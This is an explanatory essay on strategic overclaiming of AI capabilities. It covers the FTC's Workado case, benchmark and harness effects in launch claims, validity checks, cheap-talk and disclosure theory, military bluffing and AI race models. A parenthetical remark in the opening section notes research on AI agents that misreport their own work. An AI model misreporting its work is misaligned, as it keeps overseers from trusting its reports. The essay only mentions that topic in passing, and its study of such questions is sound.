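# Strategic overclaiming of AI capability as a governance and security problem

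## What it means to overclaim an AI capability

Overclaiming an AI capability means describing what an AI system can do in stronger terms than the speaker's evidence supports. Companies do it in advertisements and launch announcements, and governments can do it when they describe an adversary's technology. It matters for governance and security because investors, buyers and officials can seldom test a system themselves, so they commit money, write rules and plan defences partly on the basis of what others tell them.

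Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and its website advertised 98.3% accuracy. In its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, traced that figure to a test on academic text. Students in Norway had run the test on a model they built for an undergraduate thesis and trained on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado used the same model, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing and posted the results online. At best, it classified 74.5% of those texts correctly, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written ones.

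The FTC's press announcement was less precise than its complaint. It gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text as 53%, and an official said that it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model correctly identified. The model classified 74.5% of all texts correctly, while a coin toss would get about half right. Workado's claim was badly inflated, but the FTC also slightly overstated its rebuttal.

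### Overclaiming and its neighbours

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, whether it comes from the developer, a rival or a government. Overclaiming is strategic when the speaker does it to influence an audience. The yardstick is the evidence that the speaker had at the time, so an overclaim can later turn out true and a careful claim can turn out false. The FTC applied the same yardstick in its final order, under which Workado may advertise a detector's effectiveness only if it holds competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. (Some researchers use "overclaiming" for AI agents that misreport their own work, which is a different subject.)

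"Hype" is a looser term. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description that lacks rigorous empirical or theoretical support. This definition covers both accidental overclaiming and deception, which call for different remedies.

Honest error is common because testing is fiddly. Engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, noticed that their scores on a test of computer-terminal tasks did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Faults of that kind make a system look worse than it is, so honest error can understate a system's ability as well as overstate it, whereas strategic exaggeration only overstates it.

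A failed forecast also differs from an overclaimed capability, because a forecast concerns a system that does not exist yet. The distinction is less clear when someone describes a future system in the present tense. Thais recalls that in 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the vision of self-driving cars could be realised "right now". Anyone could have checked that in 2017, so it is a capability claim.

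Selective disclosure means publishing true results that favour a claim and withholding those that do not. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gives a mild example from 2024. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but compared its score with rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Without the prompting, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The announcement also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for its competing model. Chan suspected that GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but had no way of knowing.

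Underclaiming makes a system look less capable than the evidence shows. Bowman (2021) introduced the term in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* to describe language researchers' habit of citing the failures of old models as failures of the technology in general. One much-cited 2017 paper showed that simple distracting sentences could fool reading-comprehension systems. By 2019 newer models had cut the error rate on that test by about half, yet later papers still cited the result as a weakness of "current" systems. Bowman also describes strategic underclaiming, in which researchers stress a system's limits to discourage harmful uses. He expects this to backfire, because an operator who sees the system working will stop listening to the critics, even about harms they have identified correctly. A developer may also underclaim for its own reasons, such as to avoid regulation or public alarm.

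### What the claim is about and who hears it

Speakers make claims about their own systems, rivals' systems, and the danger a system poses. Claims about rivals can understate or overstate their capabilities. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested. Governments have more often had reason to overstate a rival's capabilities, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians credited the Soviet Union with a lead in missiles that it did not have.

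A warning about an AI system's dangers can also advertise its capabilities. In its 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported that it meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) groups technology enthusiasts with people who warn of existential catastrophe because, it argues, both exaggerate what AI can do. Some do, but a warning needs to be checked against evidence just as a boast does, and the fact that it is alarming is not evidence for or against it.

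Developers can understate danger too. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. By Chan's account, experts did better at all five stages with the model's help, and students did better at three. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect because it treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and applied a stricter significance threshold to each. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined effect was significant. The correction is standard for separate hypotheses, so the dispute is about whether the experiment tested five hypotheses or one, and it doesn't establish OpenAI's motive.

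The four audiences that matter most are investors, customers, governments and rivals. Investors and customers are the usual targets of AI washing, meaning false or misleading statements that a product or firm uses AI, or uses it well. They may also see a staged demonstration, which the presenter has arranged, edited or secretly assisted so that a system appears to do what it cannot yet do. Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for defrauding investors, is the usual comparison from outside AI. Governments hear claims when they decide what to regulate or buy, and rival companies and states hear them when they decide how fast to build.

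How much an audience should believe a claim depends on what supports it. Cheap talk is a statement that a party can make without giving anything up and that its audience cannot check. A costly signal is an action that a weak party could not imitate without giving up too much. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot forge. Independent evaluators, bodies that the party making the claim does not control, do much of the practical checking by testing the system.

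### Benchmarks and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare AI systems. Elicitation is the prompts, tools and computing budget they use to try to get the best performance from a model during the test. A model's score depends on both, but people tend to quote it as though it depended only on the model.

GPT-6 Astra's launch is an unusually clear example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran Astra in two harnesses, which are the software around a model that governs its tools and memory. In the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its best score was 99.9%, at lower cost, in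 a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps and condensing long sessions. Astra scored 96.7% in that second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Both numbers are accurate, but ARC Prize treats them as measuring different things: how models compare through one minimal interface, and how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other is misleading. OpenAI's results table placed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. The same table gave 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5,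 which later cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia.

Ordinary question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to configuration, but it still affects their scores. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in tests by the research group Epoch AI, one model's score on a science benchmark ranged from 74% to 80% across configurations.

Weak elicitation produces underclaims. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. The median paper used a model that trailed the best one available at the time of the test by about 1.3 times the capability gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was only a third as large among the 746 papers that stated their test date and used a model with a capability score, so its size is less certain than its direction.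 About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. Gringras and Salahshoor do not allege bad faith, and they did not rerun the tests to see which conclusions would change. A good result proves that a system can do something under some conditions, while a poor one may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this asymmetry among the reasons it is hard to establish that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

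### Three questions and a science test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a method for checking capability claims. The method is to establish what exactly the developer is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It separates a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which is abstract (such as intelligence or reasoning). A claim about a construct always needs an additional argument that the test captures it.

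To judge the match they use five kinds of validity from the theory of educational and psychological testing:

- **Content validity:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion validity:** its results agree with an established standard.
- **Construct validity:** it measures the intended ability rather than, for instance, skill at taking tests.
- **External validity:** its results hold in other settings.
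- **Consequential validity:** it takes account of the real-world effects of how people interpret and use the scores.

Their worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human results. Experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions on which they later recognised their own mistakes or flaws. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, with more than half an hour per question and unrestricted use of the web.

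Suppose a model does well on GPQA. The narrowest claim is that it can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Salaudeen and colleagues find that GPQA mostly supports this. A broader claim is that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields. They want more evidence for that, including results in other subjects, such as medicine and engineering, and on open-ended questions, because choosing among four options may not test deeper analysis. They find little support for the broadest claim, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Supporting that claim would take a test that covers many types of reasoning, agrees with other established measures, and predicts performance outside science, for example on logic puzzles or philosophical arguments.

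Top models have since come close to a perfect score on the test. OpenAI lists 96.0% for Astra and between 92.6% and 95.3% for its competitors on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. Comparing 96% with the experts' 65% does not show that machines outperform scientists, because the experts' figure is for the full set, and Diamond keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly.

The broad claim could still be true even though GPQA does not support it, and there is now other evidence. OpenAI's announcement included a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The best previous bound was 240. New mathematics is much better evidence of reasoning than any multiple-choice score, but it is still evidence about mathematics. A developer who claims general reasoning also has to argue that the model can reason in other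 fields.

### Was it inflated, did the speaker know, did it matter?

The HAI method shows whether a claim goes beyond the evidence for it. Salaudeen and colleagues note that developers may overstate "intentionally or unintentionally", but their questions cannot distinguish the two. A full account of any case must therefore establish separately whether the claim was inflated, whether the speaker knew, and whether the claim changed a decision.

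Comparing a claim's wording with the evidence behind it, and then repeating the test where possible, shows whether the claim is inflated. In Workado's case, the students' published results were enough, and there was no need to know what the company was thinking.

Proving that an organisation knew its claim was false requires a record of what people inside it had seen and when, such as emails, test logs, drafts or testimony. Critics often argue from motive instead. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reasons that those who describe AI as human-like also profit most from the description, so an economic or political motive for overselling is plausible. But people who sincerely believe their claims can profit from them too. The FTC did not have to establish what Workado knew, because it charged that the company's accuracy claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, none of which requires intent.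 CyberScoop reported that Workado settled without formally acknowledging wrongdoing. The damaging results were public and Workado relied on the same students' tests, so its ignorance is hard to believe, though still possible.

Astra's launch shows the limits of outside observation. The Next Web, drawing on Fortune's reporting, describes five metrics that changed in OpenAI's post after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and a rival's mathematics score fell by nearly ten points before partly recovering. Two Stanford researchers called this "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, while the settings are still changing. Some of the edits favoured competitors.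 Both explanations fit the public facts, and outsiders can't tell which is right without OpenAI's internal records.

It is usually hardest to establish whether a claim changed a decision, because that depends on what the audience would have done without it. The FTC documented Workado's price and advertisements, but not how many subscribers paid because of the 98% claim. The problem is harder with governments, because an official may cite a capability claim to support a policy already chosen for other reasons. A dated record of the options under discussion before officials heard the claim, and of what changed afterwards, is better evidence than a citation in a speech, which proves little.

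## Why exaggeration pays and when it is believed

If people believe a company has a leading AI system, it can raise money on better terms, hire engineers who want to work on the best models, win contracts and sell its shares for more. A government that others believe is ahead may deter an attack or gain prestige, and officials who say a rival is ahead can ask for a larger budget. These rewards all depend on the audience believing the claim, but the audience usually knows what the speaker stands to gain. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have studied when such a speaker can still convince a rational listener.

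Thais borrows the term "novelty trap" for a field in which funding is plentiful but funders expect quick returns. Researchers and developers then gain by exaggerating the speed and inventiveness of their work and playing down doubts about its safety and reliability. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, by her account to get better numbers for its marketing. Fear may also benefit AI companies. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports on a panel that criticised a film about AI for amplifying hype and anxiety. The panellists agreed that both bring AI companies investment, contracts and users.

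### Talk that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver chooses an action, and the action determines how well both of them do. Messages are free, the receiver cannot check them, and both sides know how far their interests diverge. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour, the message tells the receiver only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the receiver can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

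A standard numerical example shows why labs that want to exaggerate may still be partly honest. Suppose a lab's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lab wants a funder to think it is 0.1 better than it is. Labs below 0.3 say "weak" and the rest say "strong". The funder estimates capability at the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A lab at 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "weak". The boundary falls at 0.3 because a lab there wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If labs wanted to look better by 0.25 or more, no such boundary would exist and the funder would learn nothing.

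The lab at 0.2 is honest only because it does not want the funder to overestimate it by too much. Most labs raising money have no such worry, since they would take as much as investors will give. These labs all send whichever message brings in the most money, so a rational investor ignores what they say. Talk should work better where the two sides want similar things, for example when a lab describes its systems to a researcher who would leave on finding that the description was false. It can even work between armed rivals. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) found that if nearly every state prefers mutual restraint, talk alone can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero.

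The prediction that investors will ignore boasts assumes that they understand the speaker's motives and know how to discount for them. Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter in a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that most people can do this. Generative AI is perhaps their first encounter with AI, and they lack the tools to judge many of the claims about it. Exaggeration can therefore benefit the speaker even where the theory predicts that it won't.

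### What a boast is worth

Suppose a funder knows that 30% of labs are strong. Every strong lab says so, and each weak lab makes the same claim with probability *e*. Of 100 labs, 30 strong ones and 70*e* weak ones will boast, so after hearing a boast the funder should put the chance that the lab is strong at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*e*).

If every weak lab exaggerates (*e* = 1), the probability that a lab claiming to be strong really is strong is 30%, the same as the funder's estimate before any lab made a claim. It rises to 46% at *e* = 0.5 and 68% at *e* = 0.2. Exaggeration is therefore most persuasive when few labs do it. Widespread exaggeration also hurts strong labs, because telling the truth no longer sets them apart.

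Weak labs will not exaggerate if they think detection is likely enough. Suppose a weak lab gains *G* = 50 from exaggerating if it is undetected and loses *F* = 200 if it is detected. If the chance of detection is *q*, the lab's expected gain is 50(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below *G*/(*G* + *F*) = 50/250, or 20%.

That calculation assumes that a lab loses the 50 if someone exposes its exaggeration. If no one checks the claim until the funder has paid, the lab may keep the money. It may also discount a penalty that is years away, or that it might not survive to pay. The table shows the results if the lab values a future penalty of 200 at only 100, and if the penalty is just 20.

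| When the check comes | Penalty, as the lab values it | Expected payoff | Exaggeration pays while *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | 200 | 50(1 − *q*) − 200*q* | 20% |
| After payment | 200 | 50 − 200*q* | 25% |
| After payment, years later | 100 | 50 − 100*q* | 50% |
| Before payment | 20 | 50(1 − *q*) − 20*q* | 71% |
| After payment | 20 | 50 − 20*q* | any level: it always pays |

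With a late check and a penalty of 20, even certain detection deters no lab, because a lab that exaggerates still comes out 30 ahead. An early check with the same penalty deters some labs because it also takes away the gain. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, reached a related result in a more general model, where the sender can talk freely and also send a message that lowers the sender's payoff if it is false. As that loss shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk.

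The gain also depends on how honest other labs are. When fewer weak labs exaggerate, funders trust capability claims more, so a lab gains more from a successful lie. If this raised *G* from 50 to 100, exaggeration would be worthwhile up to a detection rate of 33% rather than 20%. A mostly honest field therefore still needs checks, and may need more of them than a less honest one.

### Why silence can count as bad news

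According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theory of direct communication assumes either cheap talk or verifiable disclosure. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is one of the founding accounts of disclosure. It considers a single seller that deals with its buyers only once, which is when misleading them is most tempting. Buyers can check any statement free of charge after the sale, and the seller guarantees what it states, so lying is pointless, though the seller can still say as little as it likes.

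In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six", a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that an unlabeled box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that the seller's statement allows, so the seller does best to disclose everything. On these assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

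*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the salesman discloses everything, because the buyer would treat withheld data as very bad news. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the most favourable data and withholds the rest.

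People who buy or regulate AI often cannot tell when a lab is withholding results. Chan noticed the gaps in OpenAI's GPT-4o results only because Anthropic had reported the missing benchmarks for its own model. Outsiders seldom know how many tests a lab ran, or how many prompts and settings it tried, before it chose what to publish. A lab may also have an innocent reason for leaving out a result. It may not have run the test, or the result might expose a security weakness or help a competitor. Once an audience finds such reasons plausible, it can no longer assume the worst when a result is missing, so a lab with poor results can pass for one with a good reason not to publish. Grossman's seller also knows how many apples are in the box, whereas a developer may not know what its model can do until someone finds a better way to prompt it.

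The argument also holds only if claims are specific enough to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" resembles the doctor's statement, while a score on a named benchmark in a named harness is closer to the weight of a diamond.

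Where quality is too costly to verify, Grossman's solution is a warranty against something anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers who dislike risk will suspect a seller that offers less than full cover. An AI vendor could do something similar by charging only for tasks its system completes. This would be a costly signal, since a vendor whose system usually failed would lose money on every contract. It works only if both sides can agree on what counts as completion, which is easier for a resolved customer complaint than for legal advice.

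### Bluffing and concealment between states

No court enforces guarantees between rival states, and the stakes can include war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the point that, because wars are costly, two rational states should normally find a settlement both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are dividing $100, the winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each state $20. If both put their chance of winning at 50%, war is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

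Rival states could avoid war by sharing what they know about their forces. But each wants good terms, so it may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it to protect a plan of attack. Fearon models a state that decides how much to take from an opponent after the opponent has made a free announcement. However willing it really is to fight, the opponent does best by making the announcement that leads to the smallest demand. The first state therefore learns nothing from the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if the opponent had said nothing.

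An announcement is informative only when it carries a burden that a weaker or less determined state would want to avoid. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, and making public commitments that would damage leaders politically at home if they backed down. Such signals can increase the danger, because a state may have to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious.

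Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia to show how concealment can do harm. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia kept refusing to compromise. A state with a new AI system for breaking into computer networks would face the same difficulty, because a demonstration that convinced a rival would also help the rival defend itself.

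Fearon's account has limits even for ordinary weapons. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* accepts Fearon's conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, so they cannot predict which disputes will end in fighting. With AI, a government may also not know its own strength, because private companies own the best systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligent AI and puts more weight on his other main cause of war, that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. If that is right, accurate information about each side's capabilities would remove only part of the danger.

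### Leaving rivals in doubt

A state can also refuse to reveal anything. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. The small power can pay to try to develop them, but the attempt may fail. It then chooses whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost very little. The big power may be a hawk that attacks in any case, a dove that wants peace, or an opportunist that attacks if it learns that the small power is unarmed. The small power's leader also has a small chance of being "crazy", for example likely to share weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot detect this.

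Grossman's reasoning implies that an armed state would always admit inspectors, so a refusal would reveal weakness. In this model even an armed state may refuse, because the big power might see an open display of weapons as a sign that the state's leader is crazy, and attack. It is therefore possible to have an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything, as well as one in which everybody does. In a third equilibrium, the outcome depends on the big power's own cheap talk. A tough message leads to inspections and more arming, while a conciliatory one leads to less of both.

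With full disclosure, the small power always tries to arm, because opportunists attack any state they know is unarmed. With ambiguity, doubt about its weapons gives it some protection, so it may have less reason to pay for real ones. Baliga and Sjöström find that if weapons are fairly expensive, but not so expensive that the small power would never try to get them, every type of big power is better off without inspections. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and opportunists would rather have inspections than risk attacking an armed state. Their leading example of bluffing by an unarmed state is Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

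Baliga and Sjöström's model fits a secret military AI programme better than a commercial lab. It assumes that a weapon is useful while it stays secret, and they acknowledge that ambiguity would not last if publicity brought large enough benefits. A commercial lab earns money from capabilities that customers and investors know about. Inspection would also resolve less uncertainty about AI than it does in the model, because AI capability comes in degrees, while a state in the model is either armed or not.

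### Cummings on AI that isn't there

Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, argued that AI is especially well suited to bluffing in "The AI that Wasn't There", her essay in Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* (2020). A country may benefit from merely acting as if it had advanced AI, she wrote, which is "relatively easy to do". Other countries might then try, "at great effort and expense", to match capabilities that nobody can achieve, so a country's perceived AI power may matter as much as its actual power.

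Cummings's reason is that software is hard to verify. During the Cold War, other countries could see a navy's progress in its ships. In an AI demonstration, people may secretly be doing the work. Cummings gives examples from business in which people posed as scheduling chatbots, and call-centre workers posed as transcription software. She also notes that observers tend to judge who has the best AI by who spends the most on it. High spending is evidence of capability only if a weak developer could not afford it, and a weak developer that has persuaded investors can spend their money. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. American and British aircraft detected a secret Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, but a breakthrough in AI is unlikely to leave such a trace.

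Cummings uses driverless cars to show the cost of chasing an illusion. Partly because of inflated expectations, companies had spent more than $100 billion on them, yet none had shown that it could keep a car driving without a safety driver. She feared that governments would make the same mistake with military AI, and urged them to learn to detect fake claims before paying to counter a threat that doesn't exist.

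The driverless-car example is weaker now that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, because at least one company was pursuing something achievable. Cummings showed that faking is possible and that businesses had done it, but she did not document a government that faked an AI system or a rival that wasted money trying to match one. She asked whether demonstrations and hype had made China look further ahead than it was, but did not answer the question. Faking has also become harder for some systems, because anyone can test a model that its developer has released. Her argument remains strongest for unreleased models and military software, which outsiders cannot test.

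A false belief about a rival's AI can originate at home. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) cites Cummings in criticising warnings that were circulating in Washington about an "AI gap" with China. Officials and contractors who want a larger budget can gain from exaggerating a foreign capability even if the foreign government says nothing.

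How much a state gains from appearing strong in AI depends on what others think AI can do in a war. A February 2026 OpenAI paper on international security lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI most likely to matter. If crossing such a threshold would change who can deter whom, a state could gain by persuading others that it had crossed one. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantages of even very advanced AI are uncertain and "easy to overstate", partly because opposing forces adapt. A government that accepted this would have less reason to fear a rival's boast, so the rival would gain less by making it.

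### What holds speakers back

Reputation restrains sellers who expect repeat business. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, builds on an earlier model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because future sales will be profitable. An AI company that sells monthly subscriptions has a similar reason not to disappoint its customers. Reputation is a weaker restraint on a founder who is about to sell shares and leave, or a company that thinks it must win the next funding round to survive.

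Liability adds to the penalty *F*, but only for claims that a court or regulator can test. Authorities can test a promise of 98% accuracy, as Workado found, but not a promise of a "revolutionary" product. Liability may therefore push companies towards vaguer claims rather than more accurate ones.

Developers can also have reason to understate their capabilities, because they fear regulation or rivals. A lab that announces a dangerous capability may face licensing rules or a delayed release, and one that announces a breakthrough shows competitors what is possible. States also have reason to stay quiet if a rival might respond by speeding up its own programme or attacking early. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing one enemy that would attack if the country looked weak and another that would strike first if it looked strong. Whether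 ambiguity is the country's best choice depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

A public claim by an AI company also reaches audiences that respond to it in opposite ways, which can make it more credible. If warning regulators that a model is dangerous would delay its release, a company with a weak model has little reason to give the warning, so investors can take it as evidence that the model is powerful. If the warning brings no delay or restriction, the company loses nothing by giving it, and investors should give it no more weight than an advertisement.

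## How rivals react to capability claims in models and experimental games

A rival that hears a capability claim may speed up, give up, cut corners on safety or try to stop the project by force. Most of the evidence about which response to expect comes from formal models, which show what follows from their assumptions but not how often each response happens. A few researchers have also had people or language models play out simplified races.

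### Knowing how close the race is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

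If two such teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and one team leads by 0.4, the team behind takes no precautions. The leader can then raise its safety level only to 0.4 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader could take full precautions. If teams know only their own capability, a strong team can be careful because it expects to win anyway. The danger then comes from weak teams, which win only when their rivals are weak too.

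The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be hazardous, and ignorance is safest in every row. But they also noted that more information doesn't always increase the danger, as the bottom row shows. When skill matters little compared with risk-taking and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

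Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the teams know. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner had to give half to causes that every team valued as much as its own profits, enmity would in effect fall from 1 to 0.5. In the table, that cuts the risk under full information from 42% to 23%. They also found that firms would rarely want to abandon the pledge after learning how capable their rivals were.

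Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption by adding luck. In their model, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. Learning about a rival then has two opposite effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. In the example they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above 6. Below that, a small gain in performance buys too little extra chance of winning to justify the danger, and openness makes the race safer. The two papers therefore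 agree about races that small leads decide, and differ about races in which luck matters more.

Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI would be, and claims can change what governments believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A government that believes this has reason to treat even a small gap as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that early work on the atomic bomb felt less decisive because so much was unknown. Estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides kept publishing. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was putting speed ahead of safety.

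The result also changes when rivals can respond to each other over time. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, so nobody can reward a rival for holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, they slow down out of self-interest, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about capabilities that firms have developed but not released.

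### What a false claim might do

All the information in these models is true. Armstrong and colleagues did not study lies, but a small extension of their model suggests that a lie can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on who tells it. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.5, one of them 0.2 ahead. If both know the gap, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If the team behind convinces the leader that the gap is only 0.05, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the leader convinces the other team that the gap is 0.5, that team stops sacrificing safety to catch up. The leader can then raise its own safety to 0.7, and the risk falls to 30%.

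The trailing team gains nothing by lying here, because it still loses and a disaster becomes more likely. It would need another reason to exaggerate, such as attracting investors. The leader's lie makes everyone safer, but only because enmity is moderate. At an enmity of 1, a trailing team takes no precautions, however large it thinks the gap is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical example of a false claim is Nikita Khrushchev's 1957 boast about Soviet missile production. By their account, he hoped the United States would accept that it was behind and back down. It built missiles faster instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of proof, and suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet Union had demonstrated a large lead. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched that October, was a real demonstration, but it also set off a race. They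 attribute that race to the small gap, since the United States was only four months behind with its own satellite. Both cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

### True warnings that speed up a rival

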